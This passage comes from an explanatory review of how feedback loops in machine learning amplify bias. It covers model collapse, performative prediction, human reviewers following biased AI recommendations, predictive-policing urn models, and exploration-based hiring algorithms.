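
They tested this by running the loop with real models. In the following runs, the models supplied 80% of the new labels in each round.

| Task | What they measured | Human data | First model | Last model |
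|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities done mostly by women | Predictions that the person is female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Completing sentences, by sampling | Quotation marks per text | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Completing sentences, by top answer | Quotation marks per text | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The activities came from the same collection of photographs that Zhao and colleagues used. The first training had added 20 points, and 16 rounds of feedback added 7 more. When models supplied only half of the new labels, the last model still reached 95%. The models also predicted men more often for activities done mostly by men, so much of the change might not have shown up in an overall count of men and women.

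For the sentences, the top answers came from beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words. Quotation marks were a stand-in for repetitive text. With beam search, retraining more than doubled an error that was already large, and the result exceeded Taori and Hashimoto's limit. They had not expected the limit to hold there, because beam search does not reliably reproduce the proportions in the training data. The share of toxic completions also fell over the rounds with beam search, from 14.5% to 11.5%. Because 23% of the human-written completions were toxic, feedback was moving the models further from the human data, though in a direction most people would consider good.

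A model that gives only top answers can still be stable. In another experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the share of "dog" predictions rose by 0.8 points over about 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this stability to the way image classifiers fit their training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, so that their errors on unclear cases tend to follow the same proportions as the labels. When they deliberately overtrained the beam-search model to get this behaviour, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model reproduced more of its training data. In the dog experiment, accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the training set was getting larger, even though the bias also grew.

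*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested a harsher loop with a small language model. The model was trained on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. The paper scored the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's professions. When each generated biography began with the opening words of a real one, and the model wrote about half of the text, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the score rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back to 13.5.

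Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before the model's general quality does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The evidence over all five rounds is weaker. The knowledge score fell from 42% to 32% in the version with real openings and to 25%, about what guessing would achieve, in the other. In that second version the gap narrowed again, perhaps because the model was getting worse at everything. Their main evidence of continued quality was that the model got better at predicting its training text, but they measured this on the text generated in each round, which was probably becoming more predictable.

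### When the world responds to the prediction

In the loops described so far, only the labels change from round to round. In many loops, the model also changes the people it scores, as when a lender's high-risk rating makes a borrower more likely to default. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo and colleagues.

Suppose the default rate among some borrowers is 6% plus half the rate the model predicts. If the model starts by predicting 20%, the actual rate will be 16%. After retraining, it predicts 16% and the actual rate is 14%. The next round brings the actual rate to 13%, and further rounds move it towards 12%, where prediction and outcome agree. If each predicted percentage point added 1.2 points to the actual rate instead of half a point, the prediction would go from 20% to 30% to 42% and keep rising until something else stopped it.

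Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this condition, in which repeated retraining settles down if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The other two terms describe the training loss, which is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise. γ is the least the loss curves as the model's settings change, and β is the most its slope can change when the settings or the data shift by one unit. For the lender, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so each point added to the predicted default rate must add less than one point to the actual rate. The proof only covers losses with a single minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. Taori and Hashimoto note that most work in this field has studied such simple cases and tested them on artificial data.

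Predictions that settle down can also still do harm. At 12%, the lender's predictions are exactly right, but they cause half of the defaults. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

### Model collapse

A related dispute concerns generative models, which produce text or images that may end up in the training data of later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that over several generations such models lose information about the original data. Rare cases disappear first. A type of case that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000, and a model trained only on a sample without it cannot learn about it. Later, the outputs lose most of their variety. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in a simple mathematical case, the variety shrinks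 to nothing while the average drifts arbitrarily far from its true value.

This complicates the advice to sample. If each generation trains only on labels sampled from the last one, the share of "sad" answers drifts by chance until all the answers are the same, and the probability that they all end up "sad" equals the original share of "sad" answers. So 53% of such loops would end with every array labeled sad and 47% with every array labeled happy. There is no amplification on average, but every loop ends at an extreme. With 5,000 labels per generation, this would take thousands of generations, much longer than if the model always gave the top answer. Taori and Hashimoto's limit is also an average over many possible runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge single runs, because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times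 and average the results.

In their main test with a language model, Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which, based on Taori and Hashimoto's evidence, makes feedback less stable. They also replaced all of the original text with generated text. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that replacing the old data is unrealistic, because generated text joins human text on the internet without deleting it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors on test stories increased from one model to the next. When they added the output to all the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. The larger training sets do not fully explain this, since equally large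 sets of purely generated stories still made the models worse. Accumulating data worked less well for pictures of faces. Errors still grew, though slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. The stories used as real data in the language experiments had themselves been generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For a simple linear model, they could calculate the difference exactly. If the first model's expected squared error is c, then after n generations it is

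- c × n when new data replace old data
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. The i-th batch of data makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so noise from later batches has less effect.

Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) accepts that accumulation prevents collapse but notes that the final model is still worse than one trained only on real data. Some of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only when the error grows without limit, so a lasting but limited loss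 does not qualify. They list at least four definitions that researchers have used.

The source of synthetic data may matter as much as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generated the data draws only on stable sources. It collapses if an unstable source feeds into it, even through a chain of other models.

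Accumulation also protects much better against noise than against bias. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the errors in each generation are random and independent, so they partly cancel, like the guesses about the ox. If every batch of labels, starting with the human ones, instead adds the same error δ in the same direction, their formula for the model's settings gives a total error of δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which has no upper limit. It grows slowly, to 2.9δ after ten generations and 5.2δ after a hundred. Stopping this growth would require a steady supply of new labels from people whom the model has not influenced, as Taori and Hashimoto's limit does.

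## Whether human reviewers correct or adopt a biased recommendation

Labels from people whom the model has not influenced can be hard to get. In many courts, agencies and companies, people see the current model's recommendation before making decisions that may train the next model. If they overrule biased recommendations, the bias shrinks with each round of training, but if they accept them, the bias enters the records as human judgement.

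Lawmakers rely on reviewers to overrule the machine when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision. The usual worry is automation bias, people's tendency to comply with an automated system even when it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly warned against a drug. Automation bias can lead people to follow errors in any direction, so it spreads bias only if the system's errors are mostly in one direction.

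### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people in an online hiring task. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. An earlier panel had rated these four work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

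The first round had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended both groups equally, favoured one group moderately or recommended only one group. The size of the moderate bias was based on how three real language models had ranked the same kind of CVs. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how likely people were to choose more White candidates than others.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
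|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People who showed no significant racial preference on their own adopted most or all of the AI's moderate bias. Measured as the distance from an even split, their bias was between 0.7 and about 1 times the AI's, so human review reduced the bias little, if at all. Reviewers like these would barely offset the network in the faces experiment, which multiplied the bias in its labels by five.

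*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* interprets the last two rows as people resisting a bias that had become obvious. But people still followed the extreme AI about 85 to 90% of the time. When an AI always favours the same group, even a careless choice can only move the result back towards the middle, so some of the apparent resistance may be noise.

The design also made it easy to follow the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so the AI's recommendation was often the only thing that distinguished them, and following it didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have passed over a better candidate because the AI did.

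Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. When the test came first, preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs was 13.0% higher and preference for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. In low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower. In its news report on the study, University of Washington (2025) suggested that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. The supporting figure of 13% refers to particular choices, not to bias in general.

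These choices fit stereotypes less well, but the evidence is weak. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also did not find that the test changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have shifted people's choices slightly without making them better at reviewing the AI's recommendations.

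### When the error is visible

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task that, unlike the hiring task, had a right answer. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with its five answers marked correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others that an AI had. They then gave their own grade.

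Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. They call this the "grading fairness gap", though the experiment did not compare groups of students. In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the grade gave grades that were 1.39 points from the fair one on average. The AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences among the teachers. Before adjustment, the increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

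Teachers therefore let an unfairly low grade stand more readily when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is doubtful, because the researchers measured teachers' opinions of the grader only after the teachers had finished grading, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions.

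The label also mattered less than the headline figure might suggest. Teachers ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points from a grade they could have worked out by counting correct answers, no matter who had supposedly proposed the 5. Some of this gap may reflect ordinary differences in how teachers grade, which the study cannot separate out because every group saw a proposed grade. But reviewers clearly do not always correct a visible error in full.

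Noticing that a system makes mistakes is not enough either, because a reviewer must still work out which recommendations to reject. In one of the diagnosis experiments, Vicente and Matute found that students who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its errors.

Warnings reduced this copying, and their wording may matter. Students who read at the start that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical samples, which the AI always got wrong. Those who read that 80% were correct made errors on 20%, but the difference was not significant.

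People may also find some biases easier to spot than others. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues looked at participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them. An extreme bias that matched common stereotypes changed these people's choices by only 4% on average, while an equally extreme bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. However, in an experiment by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, participants followed a risk score more when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Some reviewers might distrust a recommendation that fits a familiar stereotype, while others might think it is right.

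### Judging before seeing the advice

In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. An official then confirms or changes the rating, without having to form a separate judgement first. Agudo and colleagues suspected that seeing the rating first makes it an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments on how the timing of an AI's advice affects people's judgments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and estimated whether each defendant was guilty. The AI's assessments fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, especially when they saw it before judging. Buçinca and colleagues,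 whose work Agudo and colleagues review, found a similar advantage for judging first when people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Judging first reduced automation bias in that study but did not eliminate it.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects a reviewer's decision on that case more than their later judgement. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first on every trial and still drifted towards the network's bias. Practising without the AI doesn't seem to protect reviewers for long either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, one group classified 40 samples alone and got 7% of the critical ones wrong. When the AI was then switched on, their error rate rose to 37%.

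### Professionals at work

Online participants choosing among invented candidates have no career at stake, no colleagues to consult and no experience with the system. A professional might check the machine's advice more carefully because a mistake could hurt someone, or less carefully because of a heavy caseload. Experiments with simulated recommendations show that people can adopt a bias whose size the researchers set. They do not show how often working reviewers encounter such a bias or what else those reviewers know about the case.

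There is some evidence that professionals don't behave very differently from laypeople. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which both groups responded similarly to risk scores. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience mattered, though few of their participants were probably specialists. In an experiment reported by EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI did reduce gender bias in their decisions, which suggests that fixing the model can help even when reviewers don't notice the difference.

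Field studies often start with how often officials agree with a system, which can be misleading because the rate doesn't show whether they disagreed in the right cases. Officials using RisCanvi disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. In a study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time.

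Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 10 at random will, on average, correct 2 errors and create 8 new ones, leaving 26. If the reviewer is instead right about 9 of the 10 overrides, 12 errors remain. Overrides can add a bias that the system did not have if the new errors mostly affect one group.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges who already saw each defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, but lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Albright's explanation is that, with the recommendation in place, some of the blame would fall on the policy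 if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

Black defendants gained less from the change than white defendants with identical risk scores. The new recommendation was the same for defendants with equal scores, but the gap widened mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The gap alone doesn't show which judges were making mistakes, but it does show that human reviewers can increase a disparity.

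In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. They were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Strict adherence would have meant longer sentences for young people, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist such tools. But the Virginia judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in incarceration.

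A tool can also affect racial and gender gaps differently. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment. The assessment had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions but appeared to increase an existing difference between men and women.

The strongest evidence that reviewers can improve on a tool comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 referrals to an American county agency, where teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For some families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care, based on past records. Children whose scores were shown had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, with no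 change in the overall rate of investigation. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by half. Teams that saw the scores also no longer investigated low-risk Black children more often than other low-risk children.

These workers could read the new allegation and check which adult had custody, while the tool's score only summarised the family's history. They knew what the score left out, and some had helped design it. When they could see the score, they paid more attention to the new information. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers avoided disparities in investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that following the algorithm alone would have created. *Ghosting the Machine* describes a similar result from Pennsylvania, where staff who screened calls about child neglect reduced an algorithm's disparity between Black and white children.

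Extra information helps only if reviewers can tell what matters. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm. The judges who did worse knew more than the algorithm, but they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of who would miss court or reoffend.

### What reviewers learn from outcomes

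Judges might learn which facts to trust if they found out how their decisions turned out. None of the experiments above tested this directly, so the case for feedback is weaker than the case for judging first or having extra information. Officials do not see RisCanvi's poor record when they use it, which makes it harder to learn that they should trust it less. Virginia's judges used their risk scores less over time, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), but that could reflect learning or a return to old habits.

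Even when reviewers get feedback, it can be one-sided. A bail judge may learn that a released defendant committed another crime, but cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a judge who wrongly accepts a recommendation to jail someone will rarely find out.

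## When decisions determine which data are collected

Lenders, employers and police have the same problem as the bail judge, because their own decisions determine which outcomes they see. A steady supply of new labels would limit amplification, but the system gets none for the cases it has turned away, so an estimate that is too low can go uncorrected. This can happen even if every record is accurate.

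### A model of two neighbourhoods

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

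The assumptions, which favor the police, are that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate and that the records contain nothing about race.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of patrols going to A settles down, but not necessarily at 50%. Its final value is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls at the start. The distribution has an average of n_A/(n_A + n_B) and gets narrower as the starting numbers grow.

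| Starting records in A and B | Average final share of patrols in A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 11 points |
| 30 and 10 | 75% | 7 points |
| 300 and 100 | 75% | 2 points |

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so chance differences in the first few patrols become permanent. If the records start at 300 for area A and 100 for the other area, the officer will spend about three-quarters of all future days in A, even though the areas are equally safe. The more records there are, the harder the imbalance is to undo. On average, the loop preserves the imbalance but does not enlarge it. If the officer chose an area by coin toss each morning instead, it would soon be clear from the records that the crime rates are equal.

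The outcome is more extreme when the rates differ. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues consider a split fair if it matches each area's share of crime, which would give A 47.6% of patrols. But each visit to B adds slightly more recorded crime on average, which sends more patrols to B, and nothing in the model corrects for this.

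But "eventually" can be a very long time. In this urn, the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones, so halving the ratio of red to black takes about a 2,000-fold increase in black balls. Starting from ten records in each area, a typical run would need nearly 800 years of daily patrols to bring A's share down to a third. One area takes over the patrols faster when the rates are further apart or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 days, the first neighbourhood was getting all the patrols.

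### Residents' reports and a correction

Police also hear about crimes from residents, who can call from either area wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give these reports a weight w_r and the crimes that officers discover a weight w_d, with the two adding up to 1. Area A's final share of patrols is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

Here λ is A's share of all reports, which is also its fair share of patrols if people report crime at its true rate. The term κ compares the weight of the reports with the weighted difference in discoveries:

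κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

where r and d are the rates at which residents report crimes and patrols discover them. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 21, and x is 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%.

| Weight of residents' reports | A's final share of patrols (fair share 47.6%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

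Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion but cannot remove it. At equal weights, the distortion is only about one percentage point, which few police departments would notice. It grows when crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20%, A gets 26.8% of patrols when its fair share is 33.3%. The size of the distortion therefore depends heavily on how police learn about a particular crime. They hear of most burglaries from victims but find most drug offences themselves, so a system that predicts drug crime is much closer to the bottom of the table.

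The proposed remedy is to discard some of the data. Suppose patrols go to A 90% of the time and the two areas have equal crime. Officers will find about 90 crimes in A for every 10 in B. The correction discards each record from A with 90% probability and each record from B with 10% probability, which leaves about 9 from each. In general, if p is the share of patrols going to A, and d_A and d_B are the crime rates, the number of records kept is proportional to p × d_A × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × d_B × p for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so the ratio between them depends only on the crime rates. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so they don't need this correction.

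Because the correction changes only the input, a police department could use it with software whose inner workings it cannot see. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that uses past incidents to predict where crime will occur. Across 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run. The corrected predictions were still noisy but stayed near the true ratio.

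This remedy corrects for where police patrol, but not for differences in what they record. If two areas have equal crime but officers write up 80% of the offences they see in one and 40% in the other, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime in the first. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime does not track actual crime. The remedy also requires some patrols in both areas, because once every patrol goes to A, the rule discards every crime that officers find and provides no information about B.

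### Oakland and Los Angeles

The best-known study using a real city's records is also a simulation. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group applied PredPol's algorithm to 2010 drug crime data from Oakland, California. They also estimated where the city's drug users lived from health survey data, for comparison. Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra patrols would find more crime, the predictions became even more concentrated on the places already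 targeted.

One objection is that people may not commit drug offences where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because targeted patrols make even representative data unrepresentative. That is sound for the feedback result, but the claim that Oakland's records were biased to begin with still relies on the estimates.

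PredPol's makers defended the program by pointing out that it uses no data on race, which they said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". The urn model uses no data on race either, and it still misdirects patrols. The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study did not examine predictions that any police force had used, and that independent reviews were rare because companies had not released their raw data.

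In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) ran the trial, described in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, to compare patrols in areas picked by an algorithm with patrols in areas picked by human crime analysts. Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of racial bias in the arrests.

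This result suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests much more biased than the analysts' choices did, but it doesn't show that either set of arrests was fair. Analysts and algorithms both work from crime records, so they can share a bias that comparing them would not reveal. The trial could also have missed a small difference. Most importantly for feedback, nobody compared the predictions with an independent measure of crime over years of retraining, so the trial neither confirms nor refutes the urn model. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to run the original trial, and several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, as R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes.

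Doubts have also grown about whether such systems reduce crime. After Atlanta's police department tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% in one and 9% in the other but rose in other zones, and the department adopted the program citywide. But a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, and R Street concludes that more rigorous tests have produced more modest results. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

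### Employers who see only the people they hire

Missing outcomes can mislead employers in the same way. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, modelled a market in which no firm is prejudiced and the majority and minority are equally skilled. Each firm hires one worker and shares the result with all later firms. Firms have to learn to read each group's qualifications separately, because the same recommendation letter or test score may mean something different for each group.

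Firms' first estimates of how well each group performs will be wrong by chance, some too high and some too low. If firms overestimate a group, they hire from it, see how the workers perform and revise their estimate. If they underestimate a group, they stop hiring from it and learn nothing more. Noise in the early data turns into bias because hiring corrects overestimates but not underestimates. The smaller group is more exposed to this bias because it supplies fewer of the candidates who might lead firms to revise a low estimate.

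Komiyama and Noda measure the damage as the skill that firms lose by not always hiring the best candidate. When the groups are equally large, the total loss after N hires grows roughly as √N, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. The loss per hire persists when one group outnumbers the other, because the expected total then grows roughly in proportion to N. In this model, discrimination costs employers money, but no single employer can see that from its own results.

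### New stereotypes in language models

Many attempts to remove bias from language models focus on prejudices learned from human text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would also create new ones. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player acts as a consultant who fills 40 jobs in a fictional city. For each job, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four types, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

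To measure how strongly a player sorts the groups into different jobs, Wu and colleagues calculate a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread over the four types, from 0 bits if all the jobs are of one type to 2 bits if the types are equally common. An index of 0 therefore means no sorting, and 2 means that each group does only one type of job.

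| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

A player would get an index of about 1.39 by giving each group 90% of its jobs in one type and spreading the rest evenly. The human score of 0.84 corresponds to giving each group roughly 75% of its jobs in one type.

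For the most part, these stereotypes did not come from the training data. A model might assign a group to be doctors in one run and janitors in the next, and for most models the assignments varied at least as much between runs as between people. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when it answered directly, scoring 0.30 for variation between runs, compared with 0.47 for people. The groups' names or the order in which they appeared may therefore explain part of its high index.

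The high success rate helps explain the sorting. The first group that a model tries for a type of job will usually succeed, so the results give the model no reason to try another. Every group has the same 90% chance of success, so sticking with one doesn't lower the employer's success rate, and an employer who checked only how many hires succeeded would find nothing wrong. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, so that most first choices failed, GPT-4o's assignments came close to random. When each job had a different success rate, from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

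Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Yet newer models do better on a standard test of social bias that asks separate questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw sharper conclusions from past outcomes, which is useful when those outcomes are informative but harmful when they are random. The models in the table are now old, but Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the study later included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the trend towards more sorting continued.

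Most attempts to reduce the sorting did little. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, produced a significant drop in only one of four models. Asking a model to be fair helped sometimes. A bonus for variety worked best. The first person hired from a group for a type of job earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted the groups less than random choice would, although Gemini still sorted them strongly.

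The bonus rewards variety itself, whether or not there is anything left to learn. That is harmless in a game where all the groups are equally able, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ in, say, education.

Giving the models more information about each candidate also helped. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index for ethnic groups by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. But the experimenters assigned ages and education levels at random, so the models may have started to form false impressions about older or less educated people instead.

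### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

A bonus for uncertainty addresses missing data more directly, because it shrinks as the employer learns. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built such a bonus into an algorithm that chooses whom to interview. They used past applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

The study compared two algorithms for choosing which applicants to interview. The first, an ordinary supervised model, estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picked those with the highest estimates. The second picked applicants by the top of the plausible range around the estimate, a rule known as an upper confidence bound. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 20% chance, with a margin of 3 points for one and 12 points for the other. The supervised model ranks them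 equally, while the second algorithm scores them at 23 and 32 and interviews the applicant with the wider margin. If the estimate proves too optimistic, the new data narrow the range and the advantage disappears.

| Who selected the applicants | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
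| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model improved both diversity and the hiring rate compared with the recruiters. Its hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the supervised model's, which is roughly how much exploration reduced the rate during the period studied. Both algorithms learned from new outcomes, but retraining alone did not lead the supervised model to interview more applicants from under-represented groups. The exploring model did not need a diversity target, because groups with few past applicants have wider margins of uncertainty, which moves some of their members up the ranking. Even when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, the model selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

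The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated how these applicants would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This is reasonable for a decision that recruiters make from the CV alone, but it is weakest for unusual applicants, who have few close matches and whom the exploring model favours. The data also limited how much the algorithms could learn, since they could update only on applicants the company had interviewed.

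A separate check supports the main result. The company randomly assigned applications to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. Among applicants who would get an interview only from a lenient recruiter, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The label is still a hiring decision, so the algorithm would learn any bias that the company's interviewers share. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotion records for only a small group of hires. In that group, both algorithms' scores tracked later performance better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

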